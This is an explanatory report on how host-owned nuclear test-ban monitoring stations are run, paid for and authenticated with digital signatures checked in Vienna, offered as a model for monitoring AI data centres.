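# Host-Run Monitoring Stations and Data Authentication under the Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty, and Their Use as a Model for AI Data Centres

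## Who owns, runs and checks a test-ban monitoring station

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size, in any environment, for civil as well as military purposes. Article I, as published on the website of the CTBTO (the treaty's organisation in Vienna), forbids each member state from setting off a nuclear explosion and obliges it to prevent one anywhere under its control. So that compliance could be verified, the negotiators planned the International Monitoring System (IMS), a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, whose instruments detect the shock, sound and radioactive debris of distant explosions.

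The network is unusual because each State owns the stations on its territory and has its own institutes or contractors run them daily, even though that State might someday want to hide a test. A secretariat in Vienna sets the requirements, tests the stations and checks the data they send. An AI agreement that relied on sensors at data centres could face the same difficulty, since each sensor would be on the premises of the party it monitored.

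### A treaty that is not yet in force

The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and 187 States have signed it. Tonga became the 179th to ratify on 7 July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The treaty is not yet in force because it takes effect only 180 days after 44 particular States have all ratified it. These States took part in the final negotiations in 1996 and had nuclear power or research reactors at about that time. Thirty-five of them have ratified, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025). NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* lists eight of the missing States: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have not signed.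 The ninth is Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

So the organisation the treaty provides for does not formally exist. A Preparatory Commission of the signatory States uses its name and does its preparatory work. The Commission's staff is called the Provisional Technical Secretariat (PTS). In mid-2025 the PTS had 340 people from 92 countries, and the Commission's budget for that year was about $139 million. In the treaty, "the Technical Secretariat" means the permanent body that will take over from the PTS.

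The PTS builds up and supervises the network and provisionally runs the International Data Centre (IDC), which is part of the secretariat. Station data reach the IDC through a closed communications network of satellite and land links. Software there picks out signals and groups them into events, analysts review the results, and the IDC sends both the raw data and its bulletins to the signatory States. The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, in which a team searches the area of a suspicious event, but no State can request one until the treaty is in force. For now, the international part of the verification system consists mostly of the stations and the IDC's work on their data.

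### What the stations record

The network uses four technologies. The planned numbers below come from the treaty's Protocol, and the certified numbers come from the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A station is "certified" once the PTS has found that it meets the technical requirements.

| Station type | What it records | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Vibrations travelling through the ground; data flow to Vienna without a break | 50 | 45 |
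| Auxiliary seismic | The same vibrations; the IDC requests data when it needs them | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans, through underwater microphones or through seismometers on land that feel the sound when it strikes the shore | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at 40 of the stations, radioactive noble gases such as xenon | 80 | 73 |

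That makes 293 certified stations out of 321. At the end of 2025, another eight were installed but not certified, two were under construction, five were in contract talks, and work on 13 had not begun. The PTS has since certified at least one more station, IS54, an American infrasound station in Antarctica (on 5 October 2026). If nothing else has changed, the count is now 294. The figure of 307 certified facilities, used for example in Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, is the 293 stations plus 14 certified laboratories.

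### Ownership on one side, authority on the other

Article IV, paragraph 17, of the treaty text published by the CTBTO places the monitoring network "under the authority of the Technical Secretariat". It also requires all the network's monitoring facilities to be "owned and operated by the States hosting or otherwise taking responsibility for them". The phrase "otherwise taking responsibility" matters for places such as Antarctica, where a State may be responsible for a station outside its own territory.

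The secretariat's authority over a station it does not own comes mainly from paragraph 4 of Part I of the Protocol. The host State and the secretariat must cooperate in building, running, upgrading and maintaining the station, in line with the security and authentication requirements in the operational manuals. (Authentication here means showing that data came from a particular signing device and that nobody has altered them since.) The host must give the secretariat "authority to access a monitoring facility for checking equipment and communication links". It must also agree to change its equipment and procedures where necessary to meet the agreed requirements.

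This power lets the secretariat in Vienna inspect the instruments and communication lines and insist on changes, but not take over a station or post its own guards there. The paragraph does not set how often staff may visit or how much notice they must give; the Protocol leaves such details to separate agreements with each host. The authentication requirements are in manuals that are not part of the treaty, and the secretariat will be able to change them with the approval of the Executive Council, the treaty's 51-member governing body. The negotiators thus agreed in 1996 that station data must meet authentication requirements, but left the method to others.

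The treaty also forbids States to interfere with any element of the verification system (Article IV, paragraph 6), although they keep the right to protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty. The IDC must continuously monitor the working condition of every station and immediately notify those responsible when performance drops below the agreed level.

Neither the secretariat nor its data centre has the power to state or even recommend a conclusion about whether a State has complied with the treaty, according to the American article-by-article analysis in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009), a brief for the verification research group VERTIC, contrasts this with nuclear safeguards and the chemical weapons ban, where the international agency assesses the evidence itself and reports on compliance. Under the CTBT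 each government draws its own conclusions, usually with the help of a national data centre. So even a government that distrusts its rivals, and perhaps the secretariat too, has to be able to rely on a record from a station in another country.

### Who pays

Under Article IV, paragraph 19, the Organization pays nearly all the costs of primary seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide stations: building or upgrading them, running and maintaining them, physical security where appropriate, applying the authentication procedures, and sending the data to Vienna. If a host chooses to pay for building or upgrading a station itself, paragraph 22 allows it to deduct those costs from its annual contribution, up to half of that contribution in any one year, and spread the rest over later years.

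Auxiliary seismic stations come under paragraph 20, which leaves much more of the cost to the host. The Organization pays to bring a station up to standard, or to build one where nothing suitable exists. After that, it pays for transmitting and authenticating the data, and for any other data-supply costs specified in the manuals. The host pays the ordinary running costs.

At an auxiliary station, the CTBTO explains, the Commission's share typically buys the computer that formats, signs and sends the data, together with supporting devices such as a backup power supply. The host pays for the upkeep of the seismometer and, as the CTBTO notes, for the station's physical security. This division is sensible, whether or not the negotiators had it in mind, because those who need to trust the data pay for the equipment that makes the data trustworthy. But a signature protects data only from the moment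 of signing, so everything upstream of the computer depends partly on the physical security that the host pays for.

Some hosts struggle with their share, especially for auxiliary stations in developing countries that do not belong to a larger network with its own maintenance programme. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have been helping to keep such stations running. The figures are only weak evidence that host funding makes stations unreliable. At the end of 2024, certified auxiliary seismic stations delivered about 84 per cent of the data they should have, against 88 per cent for primary seismic stations and 98 per cent for infrasound stations. Hydroacoustic stations, which the Organization funds in full, delivered only about 85 per cent.

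### Facility agreements

Because the treaty is not in force, its duties of access and cooperation do not yet bind anybody as treaty law. Legal agreements between the Commission and individual host States, called facility agreements, fill this gap. According to the CTBTO's *Facility Agreements*, they cover testing, running and maintaining the station, sending data to Vienna, visits by PTS staff, access, physical security and the handling of faults. They also cover tax and customs exemptions, without which a spare part can be held in port while the station is out of service. Some also provide for the transfer of a station's ownership and arrangements for the local operators, as the CTBTO's *Facility agreement with Ecuador concluded* mentions.

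At the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 host States had signed such an agreement or a similar arrangement, and 42 of these agreements and arrangements were in force. The States where they were in force host about 55 per cent of the facilities. Côte d'Ivoire became the 51st host State to sign in March 2026, but the number in force remained 42.

The United States, China, Germany and Japan are among the 38 hosts that have not signed an agreement, but their stations still operate. In 2025, the PTS certified an infrasound station in China, and maintenance or repair visits took place at two Chinese radionuclide stations. A signed agreement is evidently not required for certification or access. But without one, the host has made no formal commitment. Since the treaty is not in force either, visits by PTS staff depend on practical arrangements and on the host's continued willingness to let them in.

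### The division at particular stations

Dimbokro, in Côte d'Ivoire, has a primary seismic station, PS15, and an infrasound station, IS17. Under the treaty's rules, Côte d'Ivoire owns both stations and the Organization pays their running costs. The agreement of 19 March 2026 covers their provisional operation, maintenance and security, help with importing equipment, and data transmission to the IDC (CTBTO, 2026).

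AS97, at Mbour in Senegal, is an auxiliary seismic station, so the host is responsible for its upkeep. Senegal's agreement dates from 2001 and came into force in 2006. CTBTO's *Senegal* reports that it gives the Commission legal authority to work on the station. Senegal has needed outside help to stabilise AS97, which was one of the stations that needed a maintenance or recovery visit in 2025. The PTS planned more work there for 2026.

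The new American station IS54, at Palmer Station in Antarctica, shows how much work an operator can have to do. Its operator is the Wilson Alaska Technical Center, a group at the University of Alaska Fairbanks that monitors nuclear activity for the US government. According to the university's *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*, the group designed and built the sensor array and power supply, shipped about eight tons of equipment by way of the Falkland Islands, crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat and finished the installation in 20 days. The station began sending data to Vienna in March 2026 and was certified in October, after a long process. The operator must now keep it online at least 98 per cent of the time, on solar panels and batteries.

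IS54 falls under the same cost rule as a primary seismic station. The same centre also runs two auxiliary seismic stations in Antarctica, where the United States pays the running costs under the rule. In total, the centre operates 22 IMS stations, about one in fifteen of those planned. A station "run by the host State" can therefore be run by a university team whose members may spend more time on the equipment than any official of the State or the PTS.

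Many operators also answer partly to the PTS, which helps to fund their work. By 2025 it had contracts or similar arrangements to support operators' work at 170 certified stations and noble gas systems. The manufacturers of certain radionuclide systems also make preventive maintenance visits, for instance to stations in Sweden, Norway and Brazil. Answering to both a national authority and the PTS probably encourages operators to work carefully, but it would give little protection if a government ordered its own institute to falsify a record.

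### What a digital signature is

Vienna's main technical safeguard for data on their way from the station is the digital signature, which rests on a few ideas from cryptography.

A hash is a short, fixed-length number, often 256 binary digits, that serves as a fingerprint for a piece of data. A hash function computes it from a file of any length, such as ten seconds of seismometer readings. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single reading gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

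The signing device also needs a pair of keys, two very large numbers with a mathematical link between them. The private key stays secret. The public key can go to everyone, because working backwards from it to the private key would take an impossible amount of computing. To sign a block of data *m*, the device first computes the hash *H(m)* and then combines it with the private key to produce a further number, the signature *s*:

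*s* = Sign(private key, *H(m)*)

The station sends *m* and *s* together. The receiver computes *H(m)* afresh from the data that arrived and runs a second calculation:

Verify(public key, *H(m)*, *s*) = valid or invalid

The result is "valid" only if somebody used the matching private key on data with exactly that hash, so the check fails if anyone has altered a reading along the way. Signing leaves the readings as legible as before. Checking needs no secret, so in principle any government with the public key could repeat the calculation itself instead of relying on the secretariat.

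The receiver also needs to know whose public key it is holding. Otherwise, an intruder on the communication line could create his own key pair, sign invented readings and pass off his public key as the station's, and every check would succeed. The receiver therefore relies on a key certificate, a short statement that a given public key belongs to a given station. It is signed by a certificate authority, a service that the receiver already trusts. (A key certificate is unrelated to the certification of a station, which is a judgement about its equipment and performance.) The section on signing data explains how the PTS issues key certificates.

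A device at the station signs the data, and the host's own staff often handle the keys. Coxhead and Jepsen describe the signatures as arising at the source of the data. The central part of the secretariat's job is to certify beforehand which key belongs to which station, and then to check the signatures on the data it receives. The secretariat in Vienna does not sign the data itself, and no sealed international box takes the readings out of the host's hands, though people often assume one or the other.

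A valid signature on data from IS54 shows that the data came from a device holding the IS54 key and that nobody changed them between Palmer Station and Vienna, but not that the readings match the actual air pressure at Palmer Station. A host could feed a false signal into the equipment ahead of the signing device, and a host that controlled the private key could sign readings it had made up. Coxhead and Jepsen therefore do not rely on signatures alone. They point out that several stations, usually in different countries, would detect most events of interest, so a State that doctored its own record would still have to explain why its neighbours' records differed.

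## Choosing an authentication method that host and monitor can both accept

Work on authenticating test-ban data began more than twenty years before the treaty opened for signature. In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was designing seismic stations to check whether the Soviet Union was complying with a proposed ban. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia, had to devise a data stream that both governments could accept even though each expected the other to cheat.

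Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988) explains what each side needed. The Soviet Union, as host, had to be able to read everything the station sent, because otherwise the Americans could have used the link to send home more than the treaty allowed. The United States, as monitor, had to know that the host had not forged the readings. Simmons later added the requirement that, if the monitor accused the host of a test, an outsider such as the United Nations should be able to judge whether the incriminating record was genuine.

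In this design, the monitor supplied the instruments and buried them on the host's land. At an IMS station, the host owns the instruments, which reverses some of Simmons's conclusions.

### Encrypting the data

In 1972 the usual way to authenticate a message was to encrypt it. Under a common US military procedure, sender and receiver held sealed packets containing the same random code. The sender opened one packet, added the code to the message and encrypted both with a shared secret key. The receiver decrypted the result and accepted the message if the code matched. The sender had to encrypt the code along with the message because an enemy could otherwise have removed the code from a genuine message and attached it to a false one.

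Encryption of this kind is very effective against outsiders. Simmons gives the example of a 64-bit block in which one bit carries the information and the other 63 are ones. Only two of the 2^64 possible encrypted blocks decrypt to something the receiver will accept, so an enemy who sends a random block succeeds with probability 2/2^64, or about one in 10^19.

The method was unusable for a treaty station because the host could not read the data leaving its territory. The monitor could read the data, but it could also have forged them with the same key, so it could not have proved to a third party that they were genuine.

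### A shared key with readable data

Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise in 1972. The station would send its readings unencrypted and attach a short code computed from all of them with a secret key. Cryptographers now call this a message authentication code. The Federal Reserve used a very similar scheme for electronic payments, and it shows how the computation works. The sender cuts the message into 64-bit blocks *B₁*, *B₂*, ..., *Bₙ* and encrypts them in a chain with the key *K*:

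*C₁* = *E_K*(*B₁* ⊕ *IV*)

*Cᵢ* = *E_K*(*Bᵢ* ⊕ *Cᵢ₋₁*)

Here ⊕ combines two blocks bit by bit, and *IV* is a secret starting value. The last block, *Cₙ*, is the code. It depends on every bit of the message, and someone without the key has a 1 in 2^64 chance of guessing it.

The host could now read the seismic data as they went out, but it still couldn't read the code, which might have hidden a message. The monitor therefore handed over the key afterwards, and the host recomputed the code to check that it matched. Simmons noticed that each side's confidence depended on the same hard problem, finding a key that fits given data and codes. The host could not forge a reading without working out the key from the data and codes it had seen, and the monitor could not hide a message in the code without finding a key that turned the genuine data into the code it wanted.

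The designers could cut the host's wait to roughly the round-trip time of a satellite link by using a new key for each short block of data. The host still carried more of the risk, because it had to release each block before it could check it.

In a dispute the scheme was no better than encryption. Anyone who can check a shared-key code can also produce one, so the host could disown a genuine record, and the monitor could invent a record and attribute it to the host. *HDKEM* (2026), a paper on key exchange, puts the general rule formally. Let *Auth* be the set of parties who can produce messages that an honest verifier accepts as coming from the station, and let *S* be the set of parties who can simulate a session. Then

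*S* ⊆ *Auth*

so anyone who can fake a session can also pass the authentication check. A host that dismisses a record as a fake therefore needs to point to somebody else in *Auth*. With a shared key, it can always point to the monitor.

### One public-key signature

Public-key cryptography, which researchers first discussed openly a few years later, removed the wait. In the version Simmons describes, the Americans would install a device in the borehole with the seismometer. Only they would know its private key, and the device would erase the key if anyone tampered with the package. The device would process the readings together with the station number, date, time and a message number. The Soviet Union would have the public key and could check each message before it left the country, holding it briefly in a buffer if necessary.

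Even then, the host is left with a small doubt, because some signature schemes let the signer hide content in the signature itself, as Simmons (1985) showed in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*. *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, which deals with a similar worry in software checking, prevents this by making the signer fix its random values in advance.

This arrangement would be enough for a monitor that only had to convince itself. Simmons gives the example of 1962, when the United States decided on its own to resume atmospheric testing after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium. But a monitor that wanted the United Nations to act would need more, because the Americans had the private key and the host could dismiss any incriminating record as an American forgery.

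Signatures are supposed to be useful mainly because they can convince outsiders. *DSig* (2024), a paper on signatures in data centres, explains that anyone with a signed message can convince anyone who knows the public key that the message is authentic. "Authentic" means only that somebody used the right private key, so a UN panel examining a signed record of a Soviet explosion would learn only that it came either from the borehole or from an American with a copy of the key.

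Simmons and his colleagues also considered building the private key from secret numbers supplied by the host, the monitor and the arbiter, so that none of them would know the whole key. They found the logic sound but dropped the idea because it was hard in practice to trust the equipment. Presumably the problem was that one party would have to build the device that combined the numbers, and the others would have to believe that it kept the key secret.

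### Simmons's chain

The solution was to let every party bring its own device. The monitor, the host and the arbiter each build one, load it with a private key that only they know, and give everyone the public key. The devices work one after another on the same data. Writing *E* for the operation with a party's private key and *D* for the matching operation with the public key, one possible order is:

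*c* = *E*_arbiter(*E*_host(*E*_monitor(*m*)))

*m* = *D*_monitor(*D*_host(*D*_arbiter(*c*)))

Anyone can undo the three layers and read the data *m*, but producing *c* requires all three private keys. The parties can use different algorithms, so each can choose one it trusts.

With a single signature, a host that fears an incriminating record could publish its own private key and then claim that anybody might have signed the record. The chain also defeats this trick, because the monitor would still have only two of the three keys needed to forge a record. If the host and the arbiter both gave their keys away, the monitor could no longer persuade outsiders, but it would still know from its own layer whether a record was real. In this worst case, which Simmons thought improbable, the monitor would be in the same position as with a single signature.

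Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) calls this a complete technical solution to the problem of trustworthy verification, after nearly two decades of work. The solution assumes, as he states at the outset, that a suitable data acquisition system already exists and that deception is possible only in handling the data, for example by forging, modifying or resending them. It therefore doesn't cover a host that cuts off the sensor's power, muffles it or feeds it a false signal. In the last two cases, three uncompromised devices would still sign the misleading data.

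The assumption was fairly reasonable for Simmons's borehole, because the monitor had built the sensor package and any attempt to open it would have destroyed the key. It is much less reasonable for the IMS, where the host owns and maintains the sensor.

### Sandia's advice for the test-ban network

Sandia had built public-key hardware for arms control by the time negotiators were finishing the treaty. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module for bilateral or multilateral treaties. Sandia's monitor for industrial plants, the *Authenticated In-Plant Process Monitor*, used the module so that inspectors could pass on signed, readable data.

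In May 1996 Timothy Draelos of Sandia, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended public-key authentication at all critical IMS monitoring stations. The treaty's large membership supports this choice. If each of the 187 States that have now signed held its own secret key for each of the 321 stations, the network would need about 60,000 keys, and no State could use its results to convince another. If all the States shared one secret key for each station, any of them could forge that station's data. Public-key signatures need only 321 key pairs, one for each station, and let States check the data without being able to forge them.

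Draelos also compared the effects of authenticating data at different points in the network, or not at all. Without authentication, anyone who controlled a computer or link along the way could change a reading. Signing the data on arrival in Vienna would protect the archive and the copies sent to governments, but not the journey from the station. Signing at the host's national data centre would protect the data from there to Vienna, but leave them open to change inside the host State, where the interest in changing them is greatest. Signing at the station covers both legs. If the signing device sits beside the sensor, or inside the digitiser that turns the sensor's voltage into numbers, the signature also covers the station's own cables and computers.

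The last of these options is the safest but also the most awkward, because the signing device has to survive wherever the sensor is. *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*, by Scott Crawford and David Chadwick, describes a worldwide monitoring organisation whose rule was to sign as close to the source as possible. At some underground and underwater installations, its engineers found it impractical to sign at the exact point of measurement. The paper doesn't name the organisation, but it is almost certainly the CTBTO, because the project began in early 1999, the sensors measure the atmosphere and vibrations in the ground and the oceans, and the signing formats match those that Herrington, Rembold and colleagues describe for the IMS in *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations*.

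Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) added that commands sent to stations should also be signed, that sensors needed protection against tampering, and that stations should keep their data for a short time. It also pointed out that nobody had yet agreed on a threat model (who might attack the system, and how) or a trust model (whom it could rely on). Another Sandia report from that year, *Comprehensive test ban treaty international monitoring system security threats*, found no clear consensus on the security requirements. The experts had therefore chosen signatures before anyone had agreed on which kinds of cheating they had to prevent. Putting signatures into practice was slow. Around 2000, Herrington and colleagues reported that correct authentication at the stations had been "problematic", partly because the PTS had not given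 operators and manufacturers detailed specifications.

### Why the States preferred DSA to RSA

The two obvious candidates for the signature were RSA, the best-known public-key system, and the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), an American government standard. RSA uses a public modulus *n*, a private exponent *d* and a public exponent *e*. The signer computes a signature *s* from the hash *H(m)*, and the receiver checks it:

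*s* = *H(m)*^*d* mod *n*

*s*^*e* mod *n* = *H(m)*

("mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*.) But the same arithmetic can also be used for encryption. Anyone can turn a secret message *M* into *M*^*e* mod *n*, and only the holder of *d* can turn it back. Equipment for RSA signatures therefore provides much of what is needed for secret communication.

DSA works differently. It has public numbers *p*, *q* and *g*, a private key *x*, and a new random number *k* for every signature, which consists of two numbers:

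*r* = (*g*^*k* mod *p*) mod *q*

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*H(m)* + *x·r*) mod *q*

The receiver can check that *r* and *s* fit the data and the public key, but cannot recover a message from them. In principle, a DSA key pair can therefore be used only to sign data and check signatures.

Crawford and Chadwick report that several participating States wanted this. Many governments at the time restricted the export of encryption technology, and they did not want an organisation that represented them to be responsible for spreading it worldwide. The preference for DSA thus had more to do with export politics than with any weakness in RSA's signatures. DSA also suited a network whose hosts had to be able to read their own data, although using RSA only for signing would have left the data just as readable.

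With DSA, the data centre had to check a continuous flow of signatures from many stations, which Crawford and Chadwick say took considerable time and computing resources. Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) shows that the stations had by then switched to ECDSA, a version of DSA that uses elliptic curves.

### Why nobody split the signing key

The organisation did consider threshold cryptography, a modern relative of the shared key that Simmons had abandoned. In this method, *n* parties each hold part of a private key, and any *m* of them can sign together without revealing their parts to one another. If a station's key were divided between the host, the PTS and a few other States, the host could not sign anything alone. CertCo was already selling threshold systems to banks, which had similar problems of mutual distrust.

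Crawford and Chadwick write that the method would have caused significant operational complications at a monitoring station. A station that signs its data every ten seconds makes 8,640 signatures a day, and enough of the parties would have had to take part in each one. If too few were online, the station could not have sent validly signed data.

The designers then considered a threshold key for the certificate authority, which signs far less often, but they found weaknesses in the method itself. Research from 1996 had shown that in some threshold systems a small group could manipulate the others into producing a forgery, so that two dishonest members were enough whatever the intended threshold. In some systems, a single dishonest member could even influence the creation of the key so as to learn all of it.

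A DSA key is harder to divide among several parties than an RSA key. An RSA secret exponent can be split into a sum. If *d* = *d₁* + *d₂* + *d₃*, each party can raise the hash to its own exponent, and the product of the three results is the signature. In DSA the secret numbers *k* and *x* both enter the formula for *s*, and anybody who learns *k* for one signature can calculate *x* from it. The parties, each holding only a share of *k* and *x*, would have to invert *k* and multiply the result by *x* without revealing either number. In 1997 the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt wrote that nobody had yet presented a practical way to do this.

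The States wanted DSA, which ruled out the threshold systems then on sale. The designers briefly considered combining DSA keys at the stations with threshold signatures on the certificates, but they did not want to run two kinds of algorithm. Instead, they shared power administratively by requiring several people to approve each key certificate. *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* (Craft, 1997) had already proposed distributing trust in key management. These measures protect the link between a key and a station, but not the use of the key once it is there.

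### One signer at each station

No IMS station's data appears to carry a signature from a second, independent party. Crawford and Chadwick describe one 40-byte space in each block of transmitted data, exactly enough for one DSA signature of that period (two 160-bit numbers). In Sandia's 2014 account, a security token at the station generates the key pair, and a signature is attached to each block. *CD1.1 Tools for CMG-EAMs and CMG-DCMs with Platinum firmware* (2010), a Güralp Systems manual for station operators, covers equipment in which each sensor channel can have its own hardware signature. A station with several sensors may therefore produce several signatures, but they all come from equipment controlled by the same operator.

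The table compares this arrangement with the methods that Simmons considered. "Everyone" means everyone who receives the data and, where necessary, the public key.

| Method | Who can forge | Who can read | Who can convince a third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a shared key | The monitor | The monitor | Nobody |
| Readable data with a shared-key code | The monitor, and the host once it has the key | Everyone | Nobody |
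| One signature, monitor has the private key | The monitor | Everyone | The host, with a record in its favour |
| One signature, host runs the signing device (IMS) | The host | Everyone | Other States, with a record against the host |
| Simmons's chain | Nobody, unless all the parties collude | Everyone | Everyone |

The IMS reverses the arrangement in Simmons's borehole. If a station's signed data show an explosion in its own host State, the host cannot easily accuse the PTS of forging them, because the PTS does not have the private key. The host would have to claim that somebody had stolen the key or broken into the station, or that several people had conspired to certify a false key. A signed record showing no explosion is much weaker evidence, because the host might get the token to sign invented readings even if it could not copy the key. The network thus gave up the chain's protection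 against a host that forges evidence of its own innocence, which is the forgery a cheating host would want most, and against a host that leaks its own key to disown a record.

The reasons were probably practical. In a chain, the data stop when any device stops. If each of three devices worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chain would work only about 97 per cent of the time, and the operator of IS54 has to achieve 98 per cent. Every State that wanted its own layer would also have had to build and maintain devices all over the world. A single extra device from the PTS, with its signature beside the host's instead of around it, would have avoided most of these difficulties, but it would still have put a foreign sealed box at every station.

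Instead of independent signatures, the network relies on the cross-check between stations that Coxhead and Jepsen describe. Crawford and Chadwick concluded that trust in the data came mainly from the number of stations, techniques and people involved, all of which existed before the authentication system. Cross-checking is a good substitute for large explosions, and unlike extra signatures it can expose a false signal at the sensor. It helps much less with a small explosion that only the host's own station is close enough to record clearly.

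## Signing data at the station and checking it in Vienna

A government that has to judge a small explosion from one station's data needs to know that nobody changed the readings on the way to Vienna and that the key used to sign them belonged to the station.

### From the seismometer to a signed frame

At a primary station with one seismometer, the instrument measures ground motion in three directions (vertical, north–south and east–west). A digitiser converts the sensor's voltage into at least 40 numbers a second for each direction and stamps them with a time that must be right to within ten milliseconds. Ten seconds of data therefore contain at least 1,200 numbers in three channels.

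New stations send these numbers in a format called CD-1.1 (for "continuous data"), according to *CTBTO* (Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues, 2012), a handbook chapter written mostly by CTBTO staff. Software packs each channel's readings into a subframe. According to Güralp Systems' *CD1.1 User Manual*, the subframe also holds details of the instrument and a status field, which includes readings from the station's tamper switches. A signing device computes a hash of each subframe and signs it. The software then joins the three subframes into a data frame with a header and a sequence number, and the device signs the whole frame as well.

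This station therefore makes four signatures every ten seconds, or 34,560 a day. The smallest new seismic array that meets the requirements has 12 channels and makes 13 signatures every ten seconds.

Signing everything twice is useful because a national data centre may need to repack a station's data, for instance to leave out a channel. The old frame signature will not match the new frame, but each subframe's own signature stays valid as long as nobody alters the subframe. Güralp's receiving software passes subframes on unchanged. The frame signature protects the parts of the frame outside the subframes, including the sequence number.

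The signing device is usually a card or chip with its own processor. It generates the key pair internally and never releases the private key. Güralp Systems point out that the private key never appears even in the digitiser's own file system. Sandia tested such hardware in the late 1990s, and Herrington reported in *Data surety demonstrations* that it was feasible to build it into new systems or add it to existing ones.

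Some stations have digitisers with signing hardware built in by the manufacturer. At others, a card in the station computer signs the data under the control of the Standard Station Interface (SSI), a program that also collects, stores and sends the data. The PTS developed and owns SSI, according to *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*, a CTBTO poster by Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues covering work up to 2019. By 2021 more than 150 stations used SSI, according to *SSI new Configurator* (2021). So at many stations the host's staff run a computer that signs data using the secretariat's software. A signature made by a card in the computer does not protect the data on the cable from the digitiser.

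### A signature small enough to check by hand

DSA works the same way with small numbers as with large ones. Take the public numbers *p* = 23, *q* = 11 and *g* = 4. They fit together because 4¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, so the powers of 4 repeat after every eleven steps. The station's private key is *x* = 5, and its public key is

*y* = 4⁵ mod 23 = 1024 mod 23 = 12

Suppose that the hash of the subframe is 6 and the device picks 3 as its one-time number *k*. To divide by 3 in this arithmetic, the device multiplies by 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. The two parts of the signature are

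*r* = (4³ mod 23) mod 11 = 18 mod 11 = 7

*s* = 4 × (6 + 5 × 7) mod 11 = 164 mod 11 = 10

The station sends the subframe with the signature (7, 10). The receiver in Vienna computes the hash again and gets 6. It then divides both the hash and *r* by *s*. Dividing by 10 is the same as multiplying by 10 here, because 10 × 10 = 100 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11:

*u₁* = 6 × 10 mod 11 = 5

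*u₂* = 7 × 10 mod 11 = 4

*v* = (4⁵ × 12⁴ mod 23) mod 11 = (12 × 13 mod 23) mod 11 = 18 mod 11 = 7

Since *v* equals *r*, the signature is valid. The calculation works because 12 is 4⁵, so the product 4⁵ × 12⁴ is a power of 4, and its exponent works out to the one-time number 3. The receiver has reconstructed 4³ = 18 without learning either 3 or the private key.

Now suppose that someone on the communication line alters a reading, and the hash changes from 6 to 7. The receiver gets *u₁* = 7 × 10 mod 11 = 4, while *u₂* stays the same:

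*v* = (4⁴ × 12⁴ mod 23) mod 11 = (3 × 13 mod 23) mod 11 = 16 mod 11 = 5

This is not 7, so the check fails.

The same numbers show how anyone who learns that *k* was 3 can recover the private key:

*x* = (*s·k* − *H*) / *r* mod *q* = (30 − 6) / 7 mod 11 = 5

With numbers this small, a forger could also try all ten possible private keys. In the stations' original DSA keys, *q* had 160 binary digits and *p* had 1,024, which made such a search infeasible.

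### Sending the frame to Vienna

The station opens the connection by sending a request to a known address at the IDC, which replies with the address to use for the data. The frame then crosses the CTBTO's communications network, sometimes through a national data centre. The station has to deliver 97 per cent of its data within five minutes of recording them. The station or its national data centre also keeps at least seven days of data in case the link fails. Coyne and colleagues explain that after an outage, the station sends the newest data first and works backwards through the backlog, so that the live flow resumes as soon as possible.

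The older format, CD-1.0, was still in use in 2012. Under CD-1.0, a station describes the layout of its data once, in a separate frame, and then sends data frames that nobody can interpret without it. This saves bandwidth. CD-1.1 instead repeats the description in every frame, so a government can read a single archived frame on its own years later. CD-1.1 also introduced the sequence numbers and the signature on the whole frame. Sender and receiver use the sequence numbers to agree on which frames have arrived and which the station must send again.

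An intruder on the line could record a quiet hour and play it back during a nuclear test, and every signature would still be valid. Crawford and Chadwick report that the data contain information for detecting replays, but do not say what it is. The time stamp and sequence number would be enough, because a replayed frame still carries its original time, and changing that time would invalidate the frame signature. Stations send old data after every outage, so the receiver cannot reject a frame just for being old, but it can check whether it already holds one for that period.

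### The check at the data centre

Sandia has published designs for a rebuilt IDC. In the version that Harris, Burns and Hamlet (2016), in *IDC Re-Engineering Phase 2 Iteration E3 Use Case Realizations*, describe, software checks the signatures on each frame and its subframes on arrival, and gives each of them one of four labels:

| Label | When the software gives it |
|---|---|
| Validation succeeded | The signature is valid |
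| Validation failed | The signature is invalid |
| Unvalidated | The software has not checked the signature yet, or a key is missing or has expired |
| N/A | The data came in a format that does not support signatures |

According to Sandia's 2014 slides, the IDC is not supposed to use data with failed signatures to detect events. Under the 2016 design, however, unvalidated frames still go into processing, and a technician can check them by hand later. This leniency is reasonable because an expired certificate is far more likely to result from a missed deadline than from cheating, and discarding the data would leave a gap in the network.

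It also creates a weakness. A frame signed with an unregistered key would apparently count as unvalidated, because the public key is missing, and would be processed with the rest. Crawford and Chadwick describe a stricter rule. If a station uses an unauthorised key, authentication fails, and the station's data remain suspended from authentication until somebody goes there and restores the station to a trusted state.

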